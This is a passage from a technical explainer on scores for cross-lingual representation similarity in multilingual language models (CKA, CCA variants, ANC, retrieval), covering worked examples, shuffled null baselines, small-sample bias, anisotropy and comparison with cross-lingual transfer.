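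*Average neuron-wise correlation* (ANC) is much simpler. A neuron here just means one column. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, correlate each English column with the French column in the same place and average the absolute values:

$$\text{ANC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\operatorname{corr}(c_j^X,\,c_j^Y)\right| .$$

It runs from 0 to 1. Shifting a column, stretching it or reversing its sign makes no difference, but rotating one language does.

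| Score | Range | Removes each language's mean | Unaffected by rotating one language | Unaffected by stretching one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched cosine | −1 to 1 | No | No | No |
| Retrieval | 0 to 1 | No | No | No |
| CCA | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Only if the cut keeps the same directions |
| PWCCA | 0 to 1 | Yes | Not in general | Not in general |
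| Linear CKA | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| ANC | 0 to 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

### A rotation worked by hand

Suppose a model represents four sentences with two numbers each, and that the French vectors are the English ones turned by 90 degrees.

| Sentence | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Every column already averages zero, so centring changes nothing. For linear CKA, the matrices are

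$$X^{\top}X = Y^{\top}Y = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries of $Y^{\top}X$ add up to 8, and $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ each have a norm of $\sqrt 8$, so CKA is $8/(\sqrt 8\cdot\sqrt 8) = 1$. CCA also gives 1. The first English column, (1, 0, −1, 0), is identical to the second French column, and the second English column is the first French column with its signs reversed, so both canonical correlations are 1. SVCCA and PWCCA average these correlations in different ways, so they also give 1.

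ANC compares the first English column with the first French column, (0, −1, 0, 1), and their correlation is 0. The second columns are also uncorrelated, so ANC is 0. Each sentence's vector is at a right angle to its translation's, so the matched cosine is 0. In retrieval, the nearest French vector to English sentence 1 is that of sentence 4, and the other three searches also return the wrong sentence, so the accuracy is 0 out of 4.

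### When it makes sense to ignore a rotation

The rotated languages get the maximum value on four of the scores and zero on the other three. Which group of scores is more useful depends on whether the vectors come from two models or one.

There is little reason to expect two separately trained models to represent the same information along the same axes. Kornblith and colleagues point out that typical random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so training is just as likely to produce a rotated version of the same solution. A similarity score that penalised this rotation would therefore measure a chance difference from training.

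Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) tested this across languages in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*. They trained separate BERT models on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese, and used 10,000 parallel sentences to find the rotation that best mapped one model's sentence vectors onto another's. They could then retrieve many translations by cosine similarity. In all four language pairs, the correlation across layers between retrieval accuracy and CKA was above 0.9. A high CKA between two models was therefore a good sign that a single rotation would align their representations.

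A multilingual model's later layers process both languages with the same weights, without applying that rotation first. If the next layer in the example detects sentence 1 by its large first coordinate, it will respond to sentence 4 in French. A high CKA therefore cannot establish common read-out, for the same reason that the English probe in the first section failed on rotated French vectors.

A high CKA still has some value within one model, because a transformer is not limited to a single linear read-out. A later layer could use language identity to read one direction in English and another in French, so the model might handle all eight sentences correctly despite the rotation. But that would be closer to separate representations with the same layout than to a shared representation.

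Another result from Wu and colleagues suggests that CKA reveals little about sharing. Their bilingual models scored only slightly higher than pairs of separate monolingual models, and the gap was even smaller for more distant languages. Two separate models can't share a representation in the causal sense, because neither receives the other's activations. Since they score almost as high as one bilingual model, most of the bilingual model's score can't be evidence of such sharing.

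### The dispute over mBERT

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers applied these scores to the same model and reached opposite conclusions. The background was a 2019 machine translation study by Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues, *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*. Their model covered 103 languages and 204 translation directions, all into or out of English. They ran nearly 3,000 parallel sentences through it, averaged each sentence's token vectors, and computed SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance.

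When the model translated into English, the input languages' representations became more similar through the layers of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, but even at the top they were far from perfectly aligned. Related languages clustered together. Serbian and Croatian were each other's closest neighbours and nearly coincided by the top of the encoder, although the Serbian text was in Cyrillic script and the Croatian in Latin. When the model translated from English, however, the vectors for English sentences drifted apart depending on the target language. Since this model had learned from billions of translated sentence pairs, some alignment of the input languages was to be expected.

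mBERT had no such training. It learned to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles in over 100 languages. Singh and colleagues fed it examples from XNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which one has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They took the vector of the special marker at the start of each input and compared languages with PWCCA, using 15,000 examples and 768 coordinates. Similarity was highest near the input and fell steadily with depth until a jump in the last layer. They concluded that mBERT divides its space by language instead of building an interlingua.

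They also used the scores to group 28 languages into a tree, which closely resembled linguists' family tree. This is limited evidence for separation, because the tree depends on which languages are closer to each other than to the rest, and that can be the same whether overall similarity is high or low. Kudugunta and colleagues also found clusters by family, in a model whose representations of the input languages were converging.

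*First Align, then Predict* (Muller, Elazar and colleagues, 2021) applied CKA to averaged token vectors and came to the opposite conclusion about mBERT. In versions of the model fine-tuned on English for three grammatical and name-finding tasks, the similarity between English and Russian rose to about 0.78 at layer 5 of 12 and then declined. The trend was the same before fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues had also found substantial similarity using CKA and averaged vectors, although in their own, smaller bilingual models it was highest in the first few layers. Later papers often summarise both studies as finding that languages align and then separate, which describes Muller and colleagues' curve better than Wu and colleagues'.

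Muller and colleagues had evidence that didn't depend on a similarity score. They reset pairs of layers to random values before fine-tuning the model to parse English sentences. Resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered parsing scores by less than one point in English and by almost 16 points on average in other languages. Resetting the top two layers made hardly any difference in English and slightly improved scores in the other languages. This suggests that the early layers are important for transfer between languages, which would be surprising if similarity only fell after those layers. They noticed the conflict with Singh and colleagues' results but didn't resolve it, suggesting only that the more abstract XNLI task might be responsible.

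Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, reproduced both results on the same data, using 10,000 examples for each of five languages paired with English. The original studies used different pooling methods and different scores, so Del and Fishel tried each score with each pooling method.

| | Start marker | Average of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | Languages diverge with depth | Languages converge, but less clearly |
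| SVCCA | Languages converge | Languages converge |
| CKA | Languages converge | Languages converge |

Only the combination that Singh and colleagues had used produced the divergence. Changing either the pooling or the score made it disappear.

This agreement alone doesn't settle which result is right, since the five methods could share a flaw. The start marker provides a stronger argument. In the first five layers, its vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 both for translations and for randomly paired sentences, and retrieval with them found almost no translations. In later layers, retrieval with the marker's vectors still scored about 0.3 lower than retrieval with averaged vectors. The marker is the same token in every input, and Del and Fishel argue that there is no strong reason for it to summarise the sentence before the last layer, where the model uses it to predict whether one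 passage follows another. The high similarity at the start of the falling curve was therefore not evidence that early layers represent meaning similarly across languages.

Del and Fishel do not identify why PWCCA in particular gave high values there. It removes the large constant part of the marker's vector, so it must have found a correlation in the small differences that remained. These might reflect something like the length of the input, which is often similar in translations. Del and Fishel also recommend averaged vectors with SVCCA or CKA, partly because the results agree with studies of the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable way to choose a score, but the agreement then no longer counts as independent confirmation.

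They then used averaged vectors and CKA to compare 378 language pairs in mBERT and XLM-R, a later multilingual encoder. Most languages were similar to one another in the middle layers, but Urdu and Hindi, and possibly Swahili and Thai, were less similar to the rest. So even after the correction, the results fit a partly shared space better than one space for all languages.

### A model that CKA gets wrong

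A year later, Del and Fishel described a model in which CKA was misleading. They trained three versions of XLM-R from scratch on 50 million sentences, drawn equally from English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The versions differed only in normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the network to a standard size. The first version normalised after each layer's output joined the residual stream, the second before, and the third, the Normformer, both before and at several other points within the layer.

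They fine-tuned each model on the English part of XNLI and tested it in English, French and Bulgarian. The accuracies were almost the same.

| Model | English | French | Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Normalisation before | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Normformer | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Then they computed CKA on averaged vectors from the models before fine-tuning. In the first two models, CKA was fairly high at every layer. In the Normformer, it rose through layers 0 to 5, then dropped to around zero at layer 6 and stayed there through layer 12. A second Normformer, trained from different random initial weights, showed the same pattern.

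Despite this result, the averaged vectors from the deeper layers of the Normformer did contain matching information for English and French, which CKA did not detect. Retrieval in those layers found the right French sentence among 10,000 for more than half of the English ones, compared with one in 10,000 by guessing. SVCCA and PWCCA gave values of about 0.5 to 0.8.

Del and Fishel suspect the way CKA weights directions by their variance, or its denominator, but they did not isolate the cause. A made-up case shows how the weighting could do it. Suppose that 767 of a model's 768 coordinates are identical in two languages and vary independently and by the same amount, while the last coordinate is unrelated across the languages and has 15 times the standard deviation. That one coordinate accounts for 23% of the variance. But CKA squares variances, so its value is

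$$\frac{767}{767 + 15^4} \approx 0.015 .$$

The mean canonical correlation is 0.999, PWCCA is 0.98, and cosine retrieval would still find most translations if the values are roughly normally distributed. CKA can also overstate similarity. If only the large coordinate matches and the other 767 are unrelated, CKA is about 0.985. A few dominant directions are a form of anisotropy, so researchers can check whether they are causing the error in a real model.

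The counterexample has limits. The evidence of transfer came from one task in two languages, and equal accuracy doesn't prove that the three models work alike inside. Del and Fishel also repeated the measurement after fine-tuning. CKA stayed low for the averaged vectors in layers 6 to 11, but it did detect similarity across languages in the start marker's vector at the last layer, which is the XNLI classifier's input. The result is a good reason not to infer from a low CKA that a model can't transfer, or that its languages have nothing in common in that layer. It is less informative about how often CKA fails in models with ordinary normalisation, since the other two models showed no sign of the problem.

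### Do neurons correspond one to one?

Del and Fishel proposed ANC as the alternative. It assumes that a neuron's activations in English should be compared only with the same neuron's activations in French. They argue that this is natural within a single model, because a classifier trained on English learns one weight for each neuron, and those weights work in French only if each neuron behaves similarly there. ANC also lets researchers list the neurons that correlate most and least.

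On mBERT and XLM-R, ANC rose and then fell with depth, reaching about 0.7 in the layers where languages were most alike. It also detected the similarity in the Normformer's deep layers that CKA had missed. Del and Fishel then found the same rise and fall in larger versions of XLM-R, with up to 10.7 billion parameters, and in the XGLM decoders, with up to 7.5 billion. However, they had assumed this pattern was correct when they checked ANC on mBERT and XLM-R, so we can't tell from those checks whether ANC would detect a different pattern if there were one.

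The absolute value is harder to justify. If every French vector is the English one with its signs reversed, so that (1, 0) becomes (−1, 0), ANC is 1 although the matched cosine is −1. Del and Fishel reason that the next layer can turn a negative correlation into a positive one with a negative weight. That would help if French had its own weights, but in a single model the same weight multiplies the neuron in both languages, so a weight that reverses the sign for French also reverses it for English. The classifier in their argument would therefore give the French sentences the opposite labels. Dropping the absolute value would fix this. A researcher who keeps it can at least report how many correlations are negative.

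ANC can also depend on the choice of axes, although the residual stream has no privileged ones. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match can change ANC without changing the model's behaviour or the relation between the languages. For example, one coordinate might be identical in English and French with a standard deviation of 3, while a second is unrelated across the languages with a standard deviation of 1. The two correlations are 1 and 0, so ANC is 0.5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees for both languages makes each new coordinate a mix of the two old ones. Nine tenths of its variance then comes from the coordinate that matches, so ANC rises to 0.9.

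This objection is weaker for models like the original BERT, which normalise the stream itself and then rescale each coordinate separately, giving individual axes a role in the computation. It is stronger for models that leave the stream unnormalised, but even there, a value of 0.7 over hundreds of neurons would be hard to explain if the languages' representations were unrelated. Small differences in ANC between two models, however, may only reflect how their axes are oriented. Del and Fishel recommend using ANC together with the older scores for language families they did not test and for languages with very little data. Matched cosine and retrieval are also useful alongside ANC because they detect a rotation of one language relative to the other, as ANC does, but unlike ANC they do not change when both languages rotate together.

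## Checking a similarity score against chance and against the shape of the space

Zhou and colleagues compared an English model with an Amharic one and a Northern Uzbek one. Linear CKA at the middle layer was 0.81 for English and Amharic and 0.80 for English and Uzbek. They then shuffled the sentences so that each English sentence was paired with one that had a different meaning. The Uzbek score fell to 0.25, but the Amharic score fell only to 0.41, so about half of the Amharic score did not depend on which sentences were translations of each other. A raw score is hard to interpret without its null baseline, which is the value the score takes when the paired sentences do not correspond in content.

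### Building a null baseline

To get a shuffled baseline, the researcher randomly reorders the rows of the French table, leaves the English table unchanged, and recomputes the score. Both tables still hold the same vectors, so the number of vectors and their overall shape affect the baseline as much as the real score.

Repeating the shuffle gives a range of chance values. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle $K$ times and compute

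$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s\}}{K+1},$$

where $s$ is the real score and $s^{(k)}$ is the score after shuffle $k$. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real score, $p$ is 0.001. They also define a calibrated score, which is zero for anything below a high percentile of the chance values and is rescaled above that point so that a perfect score remains 1. The p-value alone says only that there is some correspondence. With a thousand sentences, even a trivial one gives a tiny p-value, so the size of the gap is usually more informative.

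A chance baseline for matched cosine can be estimated from a sample of random pairs, without shuffling the whole table. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, compare each Finnish sentence with 50 random English sentences from the same corpus and average the results.

Shuffled and random pairs break every link between a sentence and its translation, including uninteresting ones such as length. A large gap between the real score and these baselines therefore doesn't show that the model represents meaning. For example, if a model's vectors contained only sentence length, and translations always had the same relative length, CKA would be 1 for the real pairs and about 0.001 on average after shuffling 1,012 sentences.

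A stricter baseline pairs each sentence with a non-translation of about the same length, for example by shuffling only within groups of similar length. In the example, CKA would stay close to 1 after this shuffle, which would expose the problem. Researchers can control for topic in the same way. If they shuffle only among sentences about sport, any remaining gap between the original and shuffled scores reflects differences among those sentences, not just the model's ability to tell sport from politics.

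An untrained model with random weights provides another baseline. It has learned no meanings, but it gives identical tokens identical starting vectors. An English sentence and its Finnish translation that both contain "Helsinki" and "2019" can therefore have similar average vectors before any training. A trained model should at least score higher than this baseline. Even if it does, training may have strengthened its response to names and digits, so a test on sentences without such matches is still needed.

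The baseline should also go through the same selection as the real score. If a researcher reports only the best layer's score, each shuffle should contribute only its best layer's score. This matters most when comparing two models because, as Gröger and colleagues note, people often search all pairs of layers. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 such pairs.

### The bias from too few sentences

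CKA does not fall to zero for unrelated vectors, even on average. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for tables of random numbers with $N$ rows and with $P_1$ and $P_2$ columns:

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{P_1P_2}{\sqrt{\left(P_1^2+(N+1)P_1\right)\left(P_2^2+(N+1)P_2\right)}} .$$

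When both tables have $P$ columns, this simplifies to $P/(P+N+1)$. For the 1,012 sentences of FLORES devtest, the formula gives 0.43 for vectors of 768 coordinates, 0.67 for 2,048 and 0.80 for 4,096. A researcher who compared small and large models on these sentences could therefore see similarity increase with model size even if the representations had no real similarity. With 20,000 sentences, the value for 2,048 coordinates is only 0.09.

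A real model's coordinates are correlated, so its vectors vary along fewer independent directions and the bias is usually smaller. Zhou and colleagues used models with 768 coordinates, but their shuffled score for averaged FLORES sentences was 0.15. Sample size probably also explains why their shuffled score was just 0.03 for single words, since a corpus contains many more words than sentences.

The source of the bias is easiest to see in the version of CKA that multiplies the two languages' tables of dot products entry by entry and sums the products. If the two languages' representations are unrelated, the products off the diagonal are positive about as often as negative, so they largely cancel. Each diagonal entry is a sentence's dot product with itself, which is positive in both languages, so the diagonal products cannot cancel. Their share of the total grows with the number of coordinates.

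The correction therefore sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. As *MIRCID* (2026), a study of drug mechanisms, writes it out,

$$h(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(K_0L_0)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top K_0\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top L_0\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top K_0L_0\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right],$$

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{h(K,L)}{\sqrt{h(K,K)\,h(L,L)}} .$$

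$K_0$ and $L_0$ are the two tables of dot products with zeros on the diagonal, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Murphy and colleagues trace the estimator to a 2007 paper by Song and colleagues. Kornblith and colleagues adopted the estimator in an updated version of their 2019 paper. The corrected score is around zero for unrelated vectors and can be slightly negative.

Ordinary and debiased CKA can lead to different conclusions. Murphy and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same images. For one type of recording, ordinary CKA was equally high whether or not they shuffled the brain responses, while debiased CKA was zero both times. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to a language model's averaged vectors raised ordinary CKA, because noise spreads the variance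 over more directions and so increases the bias. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the usual correction still leaves a bias when researchers record only a sample of the neurons. This matters less for language models than for brains, because all of a model's coordinates are available.

CCA has a worse version of the problem because it counts every direction equally. For unrelated vectors with $d$ coordinates and $n$ sentences, the mean squared canonical correlation is about $d/(n-1)$, which is 0.76 for 768 coordinates and 1,012 sentences. At least 525 of the 768 correlations are exactly 1, because two sets of 768 directions must overlap in a space of 1,011 dimensions. The remedies are to use more sentences, to keep fewer directions (as in SVCCA), or to find the weighted sums on one set of sentences and compute the correlations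 on another.

Scores based on nearest neighbours hardly have this bias. One such score finds each sentence's $k$ nearest neighbours in each of two languages and measures the fraction that the two lists share. Gröger and colleagues show that, for $n$ sentences, the overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,012 sentences, regardless of the number of coordinates. They used shuffled baselines to re-examine the claim that image and text models become more alike as they grow. The trend largely disappeared for CKA and similar scores, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Since cross-language studies use the same scores, a claim that larger models share more across languages needs the same check.

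### Two forms of anisotropy

Anisotropy can distort a similarity score even when the score is computed over a fair number of sentences. One form of anisotropy is an offset shared by all the vectors, like the constant added to the toy model in the first section. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding a third coordinate of 10 to each gives (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), whose cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the first two coordinates average zero over the corpus, the mean vector is (0, 0, 10), and centring the vectors by subtracting it brings the cosine back to 0.

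The other form is a dominant direction, along which the vectors vary far more than along any other. Suppose the first coordinate in this table reflects sentence length and the second reflects meaning.

| Sentence | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| 2 | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
| 3 | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| 4 | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

The second coordinates are uncorrelated across the two languages, so the model does not represent meaning in the same way in both. But linear CKA is

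$$\frac{400^2}{400^2+4^2} = 0.9999 .$$

Centring does not remove the effect of sentence length, because every column already averages zero. An ordinary shuffle would not reveal this effect in a larger corpus, because translations match in length. Shuffling only among sentences of the same length would reveal it. Swapping French sentence 1 with 3, and 2 with 4, pairs every sentence with a non-translation of the same length, and CKA is still 0.9999.

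Another option is to remove the dominant direction, which lowers CKA to 0 in this example. In a real model, though, that direction might carry meaning, so reporting the score both with and without it is safer.

Two diagnostics help tell these forms apart. The first is the mean cosine similarity of random pairs of vectors, which Holmström and colleagues compute from 5,000 pairs at each layer. The second is the number of principal components needed to account for 98% of the variance. If the offset example contains the four vectors (±1, 0, 10) and (0, ±1, 10), their mean cosine is 0.99, but the variance is spread evenly over two components. In the length example, the English vectors have a mean cosine of −0.33, which does not reveal the problem, but one component accounts for 99% of the variance. A study that reports only one diagnostic can therefore miss a serious problem.

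Holmström and colleagues report both for a range of decoder models, at the layer where sharing appears to peak:

| Model | Mean cosine of random pairs | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same mean cosine, but almost all the variance in Qwen3-8B lies in a single plane, while in OPT-6.7B it is spread over thousands of directions. Holmström and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between sharing scores to anisotropy, and suggest that the direction all vectors have in common inflates CKA. A constant offset cannot inflate CKA, because CKA subtracts it. A dominant direction of variance could inflate CKA in Qwen3-8B, but it is a less likely explanation for OPT-6.7B, which was trained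 mostly on English text and still had an average CKA of 0.58. If Holmström and colleagues used the ordinary CKA formula, the small sample of 1,012 sentences may account for much of that value.

### Centring each language separately

One can centre the vectors of two languages, such as English and French, by subtracting a single mean computed over both, or by subtracting each language's own mean from its vectors. The second method also removes any constant difference between the languages, and with it much of the information that identifies each language.

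The choice of which mean to subtract can change the score a lot. In the first section's toy model, with the larger value for the language coordinate, "The cat sleeps" is (1, 1, 0, 10) and "Le chat dort" is (1, 0, 1, −10). The joint mean of the four sentences is zero, so subtracting it leaves the cosine at −0.97. Subtracting each language's own mean sets the last coordinate to zero and raises the cosine to 0.5. The cosine between "The cat sleeps" and "Le chien dort" is then −0.5, so vectors centred this way separate the translation from the wrong sentence.

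If a representation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, centring each language separately is a good way to isolate the concept part. But a similarity score then measures whether a sentence and its translation have similar positions relative to their own languages' averages, rather than whether they lie near each other. Later layers receive the original vectors, so their output may still depend on the offset between those averages. CKA, CCA and ANC always centre the languages separately, which is one reason they can be high when matched cosine is low.

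Separate centring can also hide real differences. If a model represents every French sentence as slightly more hostile than its English translation, subtracting each language's mean removes that difference. The two means should come from parallel text. If the English sentences are about sport and the French ones about politics, the subtraction also removes part of the difference in topic.

### Similarity between models that never trained together

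A shuffled baseline can show that a similarity is not due to chance, but it cannot show that multilingual training produced it. Testing that requires models trained on one language each, such as the small Goldfish models that Zhou and colleagues used. Their main comparison covered nine languages, or 36 pairs. The models had the same architecture and 125 million parameters each, but separate vocabularies and training texts.

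CKA was higher for translations than for shuffled sentences for every pair and at every layer, averaging 0.78 against 0.17 with position-weighted pooling. It was also higher for languages with similar grammar (the rank correlation with grammatical distance was −0.64), and it rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. English text in the other corpora is unlikely to explain these results, because in a sample of 5,000 lines per language, a classifier confidently labelled at most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English corpora as English. Five larger monolingual models from different research groups gave a similar result, averaging 0.71 against 0.18.

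CKA ignores rotations, so Zhou and colleagues also looked for the rotation that lines up two models. The Procrustes method finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\|XW - Y\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W^\top W = I .$$

An orthogonal map can only rotate and reflect, which preserves all distances and angles. Any fitted map needs testing on sentences that were not used to fit it. A general linear map on 768 coordinates can match up to 768 linearly independent vectors exactly, even if the pairs are shuffled, so a good fit on the training sentences may not be evidence that the representations are similar.

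They had about 5,000 sentence pairs for each pair of languages, fitted the maps on 80% of them, and searched for translations among the rest. They also tried an affine map (any linear map plus a shift) and a small neural network. At the last layer, the averages were:

| Map | Retrieval accuracy | Squared error | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 2.258 | 0.713 |
| Rotation | 0.887 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
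| Affine map | 0.814 | 0.439 | 0.762 |
| Neural network | 0.809 | 0.456 | 0.760 |

The more flexible maps placed the vectors closer to their targets but retrieved fewer translations, probably because they distorted the angles that cosine retrieval depends on. When the search also included the sentences used for fitting, the rotation's accuracy fell to 0.775, still well above the affine map's 0.663.

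As in Wu and colleagues' comparison of separate BERT models, similarity does not require joint training, so a CKA well above its shuffled baseline does not prove that languages share representations. Retrieval without a rotation is more informative here because it was almost zero for the separate models. A high value inside one multilingual model would therefore be evidence of something that learning each language separately does not provide.

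Zhou and colleagues argue that shared architecture and surface token statistics cannot explain their gap, because the shuffled control contains the same sentences. This is convincing for architecture and overall word frequencies. But their shuffle also breaks the match in length, names and digits between a sentence and its translation, so these could account for part of the gap. Shuffling only among sentences of similar length would show how much of the gap is due to length.

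### When an alignment does not extend to new words

Zhou and colleagues' rotation worked on new sentences. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, tested alignments in more detail, using only English words in the main analysis. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters with the same architecture and tokenizer, some on English alone and the others on English plus one of eight other languages. For each pair of models, they fitted a rotation on 3,000 common English words and tested it on 1,000 other English concepts.

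The test uses 50 contrasts, such as white versus red. Each contrast defines a direction in each model, and the question is whether a concept such as "wedding dress" has the same position along it in both. The measure of disagreement for contrast $i$ is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{w}\left|\langle x_w^a, u_i^a\rangle - \langle x_w^b, u_i^b\rangle\right| ,$$

where $x_w^a$ and $x_w^b$ are the aligned vectors of concept $w$ in the two models, and $u_i^a$ and $u_i^b$ are the directions of the contrast, scaled to length one. Two models trained on the same English text also differ if they start from different random weights. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore subtract the average disagreement between such English-only models, which serves here as the null baseline.

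They could not match the two models on both the amount of English and the total amount of training, so they matched them on each in turn. They also varied whether the two models were trained on the same English documents.

| What the models have in common | English documents | Baseline | Median excess over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Shared | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Separate | 2.26 | 0.18 |
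| Total training | Shared | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| Total training | Separate | 3.20 | 0.32 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a second language changes how a model represents English concepts, because the bilingual models exceeded the baseline in all 32 comparisons. But the median excess is only 7 to 17% of the baseline. Two English-only models already disagree a great deal about the held-out concepts, so the alignment fails to carry over mostly because the models were trained separately, whatever the languages. Disagreement about each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, another of their measures, averaged 0.787 for the bilingual comparisons and 0.772 between English-only models.

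The effect of the second language is also uncertain. The baseline uses only three distinct pairs of English-only models for each length of training, and its standard deviation when the amount of English is the same is 0.18, about as large as the excess. Each bilingual condition has one random seed, and the 32 comparisons are not independent because the eight languages in each setting share an English-only reference condition. The effect does not seem specific to culture either. The mean excess was 0.483 for 100 common physical words, such as body parts, compared with 0.386 for the main concepts.

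The excess difference is larger for contextual vectors (0.386) than for token embeddings (0.014), but these figures also need a baseline. Contextual vectors differ by about 2.7 between English-only models, on average over the two lengths of training, compared with 0.13 for embeddings. The excess is about 14% of this baseline for contextual vectors and 11% for embeddings, so the gap nearly disappears in relative terms.

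The design is still useful for other studies. A researcher who aligns two languages' representations on common words should test the alignment on other words at the same layer, and should know how much two training runs in the same language differ.

### What parallel training data adds

If separately trained models already resemble each other, adding translated sentences to the training data may make little difference. Leino and Tiedemann trained four English–Finnish models of 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with parallel text making up 0, 1, 2 or 5% of the data. They took 5% of every model's training data from the parallel collections to avoid confusing the effect of translation with that of subject matter. In the model with no parallel data, the sentences from those collections appeared without their translations.

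Leino and Tiedemann first computed matched cosine on 2,000 pairs of news sentences. It rose sharply between layers 4 and 6, stayed high through the middle layers, and dropped after layer 22 of 24. The cosine of random Finnish and English sentences followed the same pattern, so much of the rise came from vectors crowding into a small region whatever their meaning. The rise alone is therefore not good evidence of a shared space in the middle layers. Translations scored clearly higher than random pairs, but an untrained model also scored them higher, perhaps because some names appear in both languages. Leino and Tiedemann call the cosine results somewhat unreliable.

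PWCCA gave better evidence. On 20,000 pairs, it rose to about 0.7 in the middle layers, well above its scores for shuffled pairs and for the untrained model. This score should also be compared with chance rather than zero, since unrelated vectors with 2,048 coordinates would have typical canonical correlations of about 0.3 on that many sentences. The peak was similar in all four models, including the one trained without parallel data.

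Parallel data may still have helped early on. During the first 20,000 training steps, the model with 5% parallel text was best at continuing English stories coherently after the researchers pushed its activations towards Finnish, and the model with no parallel text was worst. By the end of training, the clearest remaining difference was that the model without parallel text had somewhat more language-specific neurons.

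Leino and Tiedemann trained only one model for each proportion, so small differences between the four could reflect the random starting weights. They also acknowledge that their web text may contain unlabelled translations, in which case the "0%" model had some parallel data. The result is good evidence that adding up to 5% labelled translations makes little difference to similarity in a fully trained English–Finnish model of this size. It is weaker evidence that models can do without translations altogether. The Goldfish comparison is a better test of that because it uses separate models and checked corpora.

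## Testing similarity scores against transfer between languages

A similarity score can be far above its null baseline and still measure something that doesn't affect the model's output. Researchers therefore compare scores with cross-lingual transfer. They fine-tune a model on a task in English, such as sorting sentences by topic, and test it on the same task in French without fine-tuning it on any French examples. If the model represents English and French sentences similarly, what it learned from the English ones should carry over. If a score measures this similarity, models with higher scores should transfer better.

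Transfer can have causes other than shared representations. A model may do well in French because it was trained on a lot of French before fine-tuning, because French and English have many words in common, or because the task's format suits the model. Holmström and colleagues therefore use transfer to check whether a similarity score is useful, not as ground truth about whether representations are shared.

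Holmström and colleagues tested four scores on 21 decoder models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The models were five each from the OPT, BLOOM, XGLM and Qwen3 families, plus SmolLM3. OPT's training text was mostly English, while the other families were deliberately trained on multiple languages. They computed the scores on FLORES sentences in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish.

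They then fine-tuned each model on English data for five tasks: Belebele, XNLI, the topic classification set SIB-200, the commonsense test XCSR, and XQuAD, in which the model must find a question's answer in a passage. To get a model's transfer score, they averaged its results in the non-English languages on each task, then averaged those figures over the five tasks.

### Two scores that do not need translations

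CKA and ANC, two of the four scores, compare parallel sentences. The other two need only text with a language label.

Wilie and colleagues introduced *interlingual local overlap* (ILO). In the version that Holmström and colleagues use, one takes 10,000 token vectors per language at a given layer, puts them all together, and finds the five nearest neighbours of each by cosine similarity. For a language $a$, the bridge score $B_a$ is the fraction of its tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages. The reachability score $R_a$ is the fraction of the other languages that appear among the neighbours of any of its tokens. ILO is their harmonic mean,

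$$\text{ILO}_a = \frac{2B_aR_a}{B_a+R_a},$$

averaged over languages. The model's score is its value at the best layer.

For example, if a quarter of French tokens have neighbours from three or more other languages, and all nine other languages appear at least once among the neighbours, then the bridge score $B$ is 0.25, reachability $R$ is 1 and ILO is 0.4. Reachability easily reaches its maximum, because a single French token with a Turkish neighbour is enough for Turkish to count as reached. ILO therefore depends mostly on the bridge score.

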